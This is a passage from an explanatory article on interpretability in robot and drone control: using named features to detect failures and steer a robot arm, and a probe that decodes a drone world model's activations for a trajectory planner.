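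For π0.5, these named features detected failures as well as the full activations (AUROC of 0.991 against 0.988), with half the false alarms. The researchers also tested whether the features affect behaviour in OpenVLA. For 12 of 14 motion concepts, holding a single feature at a high value made the arm move in the named direction in at least 92% of steps, up from at most 25%.

#### A probe inside the controller

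Rao and colleagues go further and make the probe part of the control system. Their drone's world model predicts future activations, which a planner can't compare with a desired flight path, so the probe converts them into position, speed and orientation. The planner tries 512 sequences of commands, uses the world model and the probe to predict where each would take the drone, and favours those that stay closest to the path.

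The probe predicts only corrections to the drone's acceleration and rotation, and equations of motion do the rest:

acceleration = thrust / mass − gravity + correction

The researchers trained everything in simulation, with 500 variations of the drone, and then flew a real one outdoors. Its average distance from the path was 0.24 metres on a slow circle and 0.45 metres on the fastest course. The same kind of planner was off by 0.39 and 0.61 metres when it used a model that predicted physical states directly.

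In this design, engineers don't need an intervention to check whether the controller uses the decoded quantities, because the planner has no other prediction to use. But good flight doesn't show how much of the physics the world model represents, since the equations already contain much of it. Engineers could measure how much the activations add by setting the corrections to zero and repeating the flights in simulation. They would also have to refit and retest the probe whenever they retrained the world model, because any probe error now affects the flight.
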